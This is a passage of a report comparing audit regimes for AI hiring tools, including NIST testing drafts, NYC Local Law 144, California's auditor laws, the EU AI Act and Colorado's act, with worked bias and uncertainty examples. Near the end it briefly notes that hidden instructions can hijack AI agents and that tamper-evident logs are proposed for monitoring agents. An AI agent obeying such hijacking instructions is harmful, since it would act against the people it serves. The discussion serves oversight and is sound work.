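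All three findings can be correct at once. The vendor would easily pass the first check, and a customer who saw only that result would have no reason to doubt the website. The third check is the hardest because the checker needs the vendor's records and may also have to repeat the test in case the records are wrong.

### Independence and access

Checkers also differ in how independent they are and how much they can see.

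| Checker | Independence from the vendor | Usual access |
|---|---|---|
| The team that built the tool | None | Everything |
| Another department | Low | Most records and staff |
| An outside firm that the vendor pays | Moderate, since it may want repeat business | Whatever the contract allows |
| A public authority | High | Whatever the law lets it demand |
| Journalists, researchers and applicants | High | Published documents and the tool's output |

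The most independent checkers often have the least access to a system, but they can still find problems when its output is visible. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an AI auditing bill, *SB 813* (2026), gives the example of a Twitter tool that cropped photos automatically. Users noticed in 2020 that it favoured white faces over Black ones and women over men, and Twitter later confirmed this.

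A hiring tool is harder to check from outside because a ranking depends on many facts about each applicant. A journalist could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the year of graduation and see whether the older applicant ranks lower. A lower ranking would be good evidence of bias, but only the employer's records could show how many real applicants had lost interviews because of it.

### Standards for testing

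In January 2026, NIST released the first draft of NIST AI 800-2, its guidance on how to test AI, and accepted comments until 31 March. The draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers tests in which software puts a fixed set of questions to a language model and scores the answers. Its practices fall into three groups: setting objectives and choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

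In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators that builds on NIST's draft. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU. *Best Practice* advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start. For the vendor's feature that summarises CVs, "quality" would be too vague, but a tester can count the share of summaries that keep every qualification listed in the CV.

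Evaluators should check whether an existing benchmark measures what they want to test. A benchmark is of little use for comparing models if the best ones all get nearly full marks, or if the questions were in a model's training data. Many tests use a second language model to grade the answers. The network advises evaluators to compare that model's grades with human judgements on a representative sample. If people reread 100 summaries and found that some left out degrees without the grader catching it, the vendor would know that the score was too high.

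Giving every model the same prompt makes a test look fair, but it may hide what some models can do, because a prompt that works well for one may work badly for another. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model could do should therefore try several prompts and record each change. An evaluator testing a hiring tool for an employer should instead use the prompt the vendor ships, because the employer needs to know how the tool will treat its applicants.

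The network leaves out tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and the interpretation of results. The last omission matters because an evaluator could follow every step and still draw the wrong conclusion. NIST's draft on designing one's own evaluations, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026), is broader. Its method has four stages and covers a system's effects in use. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

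All of this is voluntary guidance. ISO and IEC are developing the 42119 series on testing AI, with separate parts on subjects such as red teaming. NIST's zero drafts also cover testing.

### NIST's evaluation platform

On 24 July 2026, NIST launched a platform on which it tests AI models itself. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), one group of participants supplies unpublished datasets, each with a task, and another supplies models. NIST runs the models on the data without showing the data to the developers. It publishes each model's name and scores, with a measure of uncertainty.

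Because the data are unpublished, developers cannot train on the test questions, so readers need not worry about train-test overlap.

The platform opened with three tests and results from one model, and NIST will accept only a "very limited number" of additions in the first of four phases. The initial tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to the programme's page, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. None concerns hiring, though a group of employers could offer a set of past applications. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad score need not take part.

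### What it changes to report uncertainty

The draft of NIST AI 800-2 recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors with a score, according to ExecutiveGov. Readers can then see how much the score might have differed by chance, which can reverse a purchasing decision.

Suppose the vendor tests two language models on the same 200 questions about CVs. Model A gets 164 right (82%) and model B gets 154 right (77%). Without any measure of uncertainty, A looks better by five percentage points.

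Of the 200 questions, both models got 138 right and both got 20 wrong, so only the other 42 distinguish them. A alone was right on 26 and B alone on 16, which gives A a 5-point lead. The standard error of the difference is √(42 − 10²/200) ÷ 200, or about 3.2 points. The 95% confidence interval (about 1.96 standard errors either way) therefore runs from 1.3 points in B's favour to 11.3 in A's. If B is much cheaper, the vendor has no strong reason to pay for A.

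With 2,000 questions and the same proportions, the margin would shrink to about 2 points, and A's lead would be convincing.

The calculation treats the 200 questions as a sample of all the questions the vendor might have asked. NIST AI 800-3, which NIST summarises in *New Report*, calls performance on that wider population "generalized accuracy" and performance on the fixed list "benchmark accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A vendor that sells a tool for use on future CVs should care about generalized accuracy, but many evaluators report one number without saying which it is.

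NIST tried several statistical methods on results from 22 leading models. One method, a generalised linear mixed model, often gave narrower intervals because it estimates how difficult each question is, but it relies on more assumptions. It can also separate errors that recur on the same questions from errors that vary between attempts, which an average score cannot do. A group of models scored about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, but their answers to repeated questions were fairly consistent on one set and varied more on the other. For the CV-sorting tool, the first pattern could mean that it misreads certain applicants every time, while the second would make rejection more random.

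A test can produce a narrow interval and still be irrelevant. If all 200 questions were about CVs from people under 40, the vendor would have a precise figure but would learn nothing about older applicants.

### How New York City audits hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied attempt to make companies publish audits of AI. It bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The detailed rules took effect on 5 July 2023, according to the city's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

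The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines a group's impact ratio as its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The table uses some of the city's invented figures for a tool that screens CVs.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
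|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

For Black applicants, the calculation is 43.6 ÷ 51.7 = 0.84. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

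The auditor calculates separate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal a gap that the broader categories hide. In the city's example, women as a whole have a ratio of 0.98 and Native Americans 0.85, but Native American women have 0.79. That figure rests on 17 applicants, of whom the tool selected seven. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules require employers to publish the number of applicants but no measure of uncertainty, so readers have to notice the problem themselves. (An auditor may leave a group below 2% of the data out of the ratios, but the summary must give the reason and the group's figures.)

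If a tool gives scores and leaves the selection to recruiters, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss a serious gap. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, which gives a perfect impact ratio of 1.00. If the employer then interviews the top 20, and 16 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate.

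The required calculations cover only sex, race and ethnicity. An audit of the CV-sorting tool could therefore be correct and complete without mentioning that applicants over 55 or with a past illness rank lower. It also would not establish whether highly ranked applicants can do the job.

The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the vendor or employer. The vendor can arrange the audit and supply data from several employers, who may all rely on the same audit. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own data to a shared audit, but pooling data can hide a problem at one company. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave many decisions to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

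### Evidence on Local Law 144

Few employers publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices telling applicants about a tool from 13 (3.3%).

These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because some may not use such a tool and others may have decided that theirs is exempt. Under the city's definition, the law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer could avoid the audit by saying that its recruiters give equal weight to the score and their own reading of the CV. Outsiders cannot tell that employer from one that ignores the law, which the study calls "null compliance".

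The same discretion makes the published results hard to interpret. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. Perhaps most hiring tools treat these groups fairly evenly, but an employer with a bad result also has a strong reason to stop using its tool or decide that the law does not cover it. The 18 reports are therefore poor evidence about tools with no published audit.

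The New York State Comptroller then audited how the city's consumer and worker protection department enforced the law. The audit, published in December 2025, covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit found enforcement "ineffective", partly because the department handled complaints poorly and reviewed compliance inaccurately.

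*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the city had found one. The gap is large enough to show that the city was missing problems it could have found, although the 17 instances are only potential violations and 32 companies are too few to give a reliable rate for the whole city. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, urging the city to look for violations more actively.

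That would help, since applicants have difficulty complaining. An employer can meet the notice requirement by posting a notice on the employment section of its website ten business days before it uses the tool. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process if there is one, but the employer does not have to offer one.

Neither investigation measured whether hiring became fairer, but together they give a good explanation of why the law has produced so little public information. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and for two years the city rarely caught those who decided wrongly.

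### California's registry and independent verifiers

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors, and SB 813, which lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) with expertise in assessing AI risks.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | SB 813 takes effect |
| By 1 January 2028 | The state's Government Operations Agency sets the application requirements and criteria for IVOs |
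| By 1 January 2029 | The agency opens the registry and a channel for reporting misconduct by auditors |
| From 1 January 2029 | Only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct "covered" AI audits |

A company, partnership, university, nonprofit or individual that audits AI for others can apply to become an independent verification organization (IVO). GovBuddy's text of *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider at least whether the applicant can assess a system's risks and explain its methods, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result of the assessment.

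The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary, so no company has to hire an IVO. But an audit that follows a standard identified under SB 813 gives a developer a modest legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from the developer's AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is much weaker than Texas's defence, which can excuse a company altogether.

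AB 1405 has more force, but it regulates auditors and does not require anyone to be audited. It covers audits that assess the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). These audits mainly check whether an organisation follows its process, so a laboratory that only measures how accurately the CV-sorting tool ranks people might not need to register.

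A registered auditor must use widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. The auditor gives the company a signed report containing the results, the evidence for them and possible remedies for any failures. The report must also state the audit's limitations, including any important systems or information the auditor could not see. This requirement is probably the law's best feature, because a clean result means little if, for example, the vendor withheld data on older applicants. However, the law does not require anyone to publish the report.

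The independence rules forbid auditors to check their own work or to take a job with the company during the audit. Auditors also may not assign anyone to the audit who held a relevant post at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after an audit. The final version drops that ban, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and take a job with the company soon afterwards. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

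The June 2026 version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards for AI systems. The enacted law drops the commission and has the agency consult working groups to identify standards. California will know who its auditors are by 2029, but it may still lack agreement on what a safe system has to achieve. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against defined expectations, and called the laws a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

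### Assessors inside AI companies

Two of the largest AI developers have let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic announced its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Both work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
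| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

On these terms, METR has the stronger position at Anthropic. Staff with broad access can follow an unexpected problem from one team to another, whereas evaluators limited to an agreed scope may have to stop before they can investigate it fully. "Confidential information" could also cover a lot, since a company can regard most of its unpublished test results as confidential. OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage of involving four organisations, which are less likely to share the same blind spots. Anthropic has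 other evaluators too, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

A right to request a delay in publication is weaker than a right to impose one, but a warning about a model is much less useful if it appears three months after the release.

Embedded assessors are unusually well placed to check whether a company's published statements are true, because they can compare a safety report with the evidence staff used to write it. California's SB 53 does not require developers to give evaluators this kind of access.

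Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The access may be similar, but Anthropic and OpenAI chose their assessors, whereas a bank cannot choose its regulator. The assessors may therefore be tempted to be lenient, as certifiers are.

In June 2026, Anthropic itself proposed a law that would reduce this problem by requiring independent evaluation. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the proposal, evaluators would receive the unredacted risk report and access to the developer's most capable models. They would then publish a review stating whether they disagreed with the company's main claims and whether its redactions were appropriate. The review of redactions would be especially useful to outsiders, who cannot tell whether a redacted paragraph contains a trade secret or a bad test result.

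## The standards compared on one hiring system

Suppose that in January 2028 the CV-sorting vendor launches a redesigned tool and sells it to a private retailer with offices in Denver and Dublin and to a public university in Ireland. Both customers use the tool to rank applicants for office jobs, and their recruiters then decide whom to interview. Colorado's act and the EU's rules for hiring tools should both apply by then.

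Leaving the decision to recruiters does not exempt the tool from either law. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives almost the same tool as an example of a high-risk system, because the rankings are a primary input even if recruiters can override them. In Colorado, ranking people counts as "materially influencing" a decision if the ranking is more than a trivial factor, according to Particle News' *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules With Decision-Focused Framework*.

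The retailer also has to know where its applicants are. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* explains that a US company may fall directly under the AI Act if it uses AI to assess candidates in the EU. If staff in Denver use the system to rank applicants for a job in Dublin, the retailer should expect the EU rules to apply.

### What each organisation writes

| Instrument | Vendor | Retailer | University |
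|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF (optional) | Risk register, risk tolerance, test reports | List of its AI systems, its own risk tolerance, log of complaints | Same as the retailer |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (optional) | AI policy, impact assessments, Statement of Applicability, internal audit reports | The same kinds of record about its use of AI, if it wants its own certificate | Same as the retailer |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (optional) | Impact assessment of the tool | Impact assessment of its own use | Same as the retailer |
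| EN 18286 (optional) | Compliance strategy and procedures for design, testing, data and monitoring | Nothing | Nothing |
| AI Act | Technical documentation, instructions for use, declaration of conformity, database entry | Notices to applicants, logs, names of the staff who oversee the tool | Same as the retailer, plus a fundamental rights impact assessment and perhaps a database entry |
| Colorado's act | Description of uses, training data and limitations; compliance records | Notices, explanations of rejections, compliance records | Nothing |

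The vendor writes the most because the AI Act puts most duties on the provider. The Act gives small vendors some relief by letting providers implement their quality management systems in proportion to their size, but the system must still be rigorous enough to make the tool comply. The 2026 amendment added an express mention of small and medium-sized firms to this rule.

The customers have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight of the tool to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and keep any tool logs they control for at least six months. If a customer has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the tool and inform the vendor and the authority. Both customers will almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment too, and the Act requires them to use the vendor's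 instructions when they write it.

A customer can also become a provider without meaning to. Under the amended Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, this happens if a customer puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. If the university retrained the tool on its own past appointments, it might have to write the technical documentation and sign the declaration of conformity itself. A retailer that used a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs could face the same duties, because it would have given the chatbot a high-risk purpose.

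The vendor and the retailer should also review their contract, as Holland & Knight (2026) recommend, because it may contain terms on liability for discrimination that Colorado's act voids.

### Why the university may owe an extra assessment

Only the university is likely to have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, because for hiring tools Article 27 of the AI Act applies only to deployers that are "bodies governed by public law" or private entities that provide public services.

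A public university will normally be a body governed by public law, so it would have to carry out the assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 96* mentions education among the services linked to tasks in the public interest, so a private university could have to carry it out too. The retailer sells clothes and groceries, so the article does not cover it. This would be less clear if the retailer also ran clinics, since the recital also mentions healthcare.

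Article 27 requires the university to assess the tool even if the tool is used only to hire accountants, because the duty is not limited to decisions about the people a public body serves.

It is less clear whether the university must publish anything. Deployers that are "public authorities" must register in the EU database and include a summary of the assessment. That phrase may be narrower than "bodies governed by public law", so the university could have to do the assessment but not register. If it counts as a public authority, it must also check that the vendor has registered the tool, and may not use the tool if the vendor hasn't.

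If the vendor had put the same design on sale before 2 December 2027, the retailer could keep using it without these duties, but systems intended for public authorities lose that exemption in August 2030.

This distinction between public and private bodies is hard to defend for hiring. Public bodies deserve closer scrutiny when they decide on benefits or housing, because people cannot take their claims elsewhere. But a job applicant can apply to many employers, public or private, and a large retailer may reject far more people than a university does.

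### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | Who is bound | What is examined | What must be written | Who sees it | Who checks it | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | Nobody | Risk management in the organisation and for each system | Nothing compulsory | Whoever the organisation chooses | The organisation | Nothing, unless a law or contract refers to the framework |
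| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that want a certificate | The management system | Policy, risk criteria, impact assessments, Statement of Applicability | The certifier; others if the organisation agrees | An independent certifier | No certificate, or a suspended one |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody | One system's effects on people and society | Nothing compulsory | Whoever the organisation chooses | The organisation | Nothing |
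| EN 18286 | Providers that want the presumption of conformity | The provider's quality management system | Compliance strategy and procedures | An authority that investigates | The provider, then possibly an authority | No presumption of conformity |
| AI Act, provider's duties | Vendor | The tool and the quality management system | Technical documentation, instructions, declaration, database entry | Authorities, customers and, in part, the public | The vendor, then possibly an authority | Fines or withdrawal of the tool |
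| AI Act, Article 26 | Both customers | How they use the tool | Notices and logs | Applicants and authorities | An authority | Fines |
| AI Act, Article 27 | University | Effects on fundamental rights | A six-part assessment | An authority | Nobody has to approve it before use | Penalties under national law |
| Colorado's act | Vendor and retailer | The tool's part in decisions about people | Descriptions, notices, explanations, records | The retailer, applicants and the attorney general | The attorney general | A lawsuit, usually after 60 days to correct the violation |

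ISO/IEC 42001 is the only entry in the table that involves a routine outside check, and it is voluntary. The AI Act does not require an independent inspection of hiring tools before they go on sale, although buyers may assume it does for high-risk systems. According to the final text of the 2026 amendment, from the Council of the EU, outside assessment bodies currently deal with only one of the uses in Annex III, biometric systems. The vendor can therefore assess its own hiring tool and sign the declaration of conformity.

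The certifier does not test the rankings, so it doesn't fill this gap. Unless a customer pays for a test or an authority investigates, applicants may be the first outsiders to find out how the tool treats them.

### What crosswalks can and cannot do

A crosswalk matches the provisions of one document to those of another, so that a company can see where work it has done for one might also satisfy the other. The best-known one for AI matches NIST's framework to ISO/IEC 42001. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* names Microsoft as its provider, though people often treat it as NIST's own. NIST checks that the crosswalks it lists describe the framework accurately, but warns that a listing does not endorse the other document or mean that either document fully covers the other.

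The crosswalk, which NIST hosts, gives at least one counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 for each of the 72 subcategories. A vendor could easily conclude that its certificate proves it follows the whole NIST framework. But some of the matches are loose:

- MEASURE 3.3 calls for a way for affected people to report problems and appeal against outcomes. The crosswalk matches it to controls on user information, incident communication and external reporting. A rejected applicant could use the vendor's web form to report harm, but none of these controls gives her an appeal.
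- MEASURE 2.11 calls for an evaluation of fairness and bias. The crosswalk matches it to controls on assessing impacts on people and society. The vendor could write such an assessment without comparing the rankings of older and younger applicants.

The crosswalk also uses the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 and contains mistakes. For example, it labels B.2.2 "Customers" in one row but correctly labels it "AI policy" elsewhere. It is a good index to the two documents, but a company should read both provisions before relying on a match.

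NIST (2025) hosts a more cautious crosswalk, supplied by the US committee INCITS/AI, for ISO/IEC 42005. It compares the standard with NIST's 19 categories and leaves eight of them blank, including all four under Manage. This somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the crosswalk uses a draft, and the published standard has a section on measures to address harm. A gap remains, though. An impact assessment can identify the 60 applicants who lost interviews because of a past illness, but someone still has to set priorities, pay for the repair and check that it worked.

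In a more ambitious paper from August 2026, Dhiman seeks a single taxonomy for NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act, built from eight subjects such as data governance, human oversight and monitoring. A company would keep one register of its controls and link each control to the provisions it helps meet and to the evidence that it works. The vendor's bias test would appear once, with links to MEASURE 2.11, the ISO controls and Article 10 of the Act.

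The paper also separates five aspects that ordinary crosswalks tend to merge: a document's purpose, what it governs, how it treats risk, its controls and the evidence it calls for. The treatment of risk matters most for the CV-sorting tool, which the AI Act classes as high-risk because of its use, even if the vendor's tests find almost no bias. Dhiman recommends recording both the legal category and the test result instead of averaging them or letting a good test result override the category. He also calls it a "category error" to treat a voluntary certificate as evidence of legal compliance.

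This is sensible advice, but nobody has shown that the taxonomy saves work or reveals gaps, and Dhiman proposes testing this in future research. One of the eight subjects also combines the technical documentation for authorities, the instructions for customers and the notices for the public. A vendor that treated these as one document would give applicants more detail than they need or leave out detail that authorities need.

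### Data quality in three texts

Suppose 9,000 of the vendor's 300,000 past applications, or 3%, came from people over 55, while 12% of applicants at the retailer's Dublin office are over 55. All three texts in Dhiman's taxonomy address data quality but require different things of the vendor.

| Text | Duty | What the vendor has to do about the 3% |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, MAP 2.3 | Identify and document considerations about data, such as representativeness and suitability | Record that the data contain few older applicants |
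| ISO/IEC 42001, control A.7.4 | Set requirements for data quality and use data that meet them | Meet its own requirements, which might not mention age |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Use data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors | Be able to show that 9,000 applications are enough, or improve the data |

Only the AI Act sets a standard that the vendor does not choose. The vendor could follow NIST by honestly documenting the problem and leaving the data unchanged. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it could pass an audit if its own requirement allowed up to 1% of CVs to be duplicates. It could also leave A.7.4 out of its Statement of Applicability if it gave an acceptable reason.

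That standard still requires judgement, because the European Commission's *Article 10* gives no percentage. The difference between 3% and 12% does not prove a breach, since 9,000 applications may be enough to train and test the model. The vendor may have a worse problem if past recruiters unfairly rejected older people. Collecting another 27,000 of those decisions would bring the share close to 12%, but it would also give the model more examples of that bias. *Article 10* separately requires the vendor to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them.

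Article 26 of the Act uses almost the same words for a different duty. Customers must ensure that input data, meaning what they put into the tool, are "relevant and sufficiently representative", as far as they control those data. If the university's application form asked only about the past ten years of work, the tool would have no information about much of an older applicant's experience. The university would have to fix the form, however good the vendor's training data were.

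Colorado requires less. Developers have to document the categories of their training data, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*. "Past job applications" might be enough, in which case the retailer would learn about the 3% only if the vendor disclosed it as a known limitation.

To test for bias against people with a past illness, the vendor may need their health data, which EU law specially protects. The amended AI Act allows a provider to use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. The vendor must not let other parties access the data, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 may encourage the test, but neither can give the vendor legal permission to run it.

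### What to write once

The vendor can usually reuse facts across documents, but it should write its legal conclusions separately. The finding that the tool shortlists applicants over 55 at 70% of the rate for younger ones belongs in the risk register, the impact assessment and the technical documentation. But the vendor may reach different conclusions about whether this risk is acceptable under its own risk criteria, the AI Act and discrimination law.

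| Write once | Reuse it for | Adapt it by |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the tool and its purpose | All six instruments | Shortening it for applicants |
| Account of the training data | All six instruments | Adding origins, preparation and bias checks for the AI Act |
| Bias and accuracy tests | NIST, ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 42005 and the AI Act | Explaining the results to recruiters in the instructions |
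| Register of risks and impacts | NIST, ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 42005, the AI Act and the university's rights assessment | Recording the legal category separately from the measured risk |
| Log of incidents and complaints | NIST, ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 and the AI Act | Following each law's deadline and definition of an incident |

Each shared record needs a date and a version number so that, if the vendor corrects a test result, it can find every document that cites the old one. Otherwise, the vendor could still be advertising a rate of 95% on its website long after correcting it to 70% in its technical file.

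Other records must stay separate because each has a particular signatory, reader or legal function. The vendor takes responsibility for the tool by signing the EU declaration of conformity, which no certificate can replace. The Statement of Applicability explains the vendor's choice of ISO controls, which Article 27 does not cover. The university must submit its rights assessment on the official template, though it can draw on the vendor's assessment and refer to its own data protection assessment.

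The retailer's explanations to rejected applicants in Colorado are the hardest to standardise. The retailer can reuse a paragraph about how the tool works, but each explanation has to describe the tool's part in that person's rejection.

One storage policy will not suit every record. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that developers must keep their compliance records for three years, and the retailer must do the same with its own. The AI Act requires customers to keep logs for at least six months, subject to data protection law. If the retailer kept everything about its Dublin applicants for three years to match Colorado, it might be storing personal data for longer than EU law allows.

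### What a frontier developer would find missing

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models would find these instruments useful for organising responsibilities, records and reviews, but much less useful for the decisions that could cause the most harm. None of the instruments in the comparison table sets a level of dangerous capability at which a developer must stop training a model or withhold it from release. They also don't specify how strongly to protect a model against theft, or which tests it should pass before the company's own staff use it.

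The strictest duties in the table depend on a system's particular use. The vendor can define how its tool should rank CVs and then test whether it does. A general-purpose model has thousands of possible uses, and it can cause harm inside a laboratory before it has any customers. California's SB 53, the EU code of practice and the AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models cover some of these risks, so a frontier developer should start with those.

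The AI Act also lets some developers avoid part of the work of helping their customers. If a company turns a general-purpose AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to supply technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. It escapes this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not put the system to high-risk use. A chatbot developer could therefore add one sentence to its terms and leave a retailer that used the chatbot to rank CVs with all the duties of a provider and little of the information. (A company that supplies a model for a high-risk tool under contract still has to agree in writing on the help it will give.)

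Dhiman writes that NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act only partly address general-purpose and agentic systems. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) argue in *Traccia* that tests before release miss failures that appear only in operation, such as hidden instructions that hijack an agent or problems that spread between agents. They propose recording each prompt and tool use in a log that reveals tampering. They are describing their own monitoring product, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the point is sound. If the CV-sorting tool could also search the web and email applicants, a bias test of its rankings would reveal little about how it might use those abilities.

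The AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, and ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on event logs. But none of the instruments in the table sets a time limit for developers to notice and stop a dangerous action. Logs only help if someone reads them in time, and an agent can take thousands of actions before the next annual audit.
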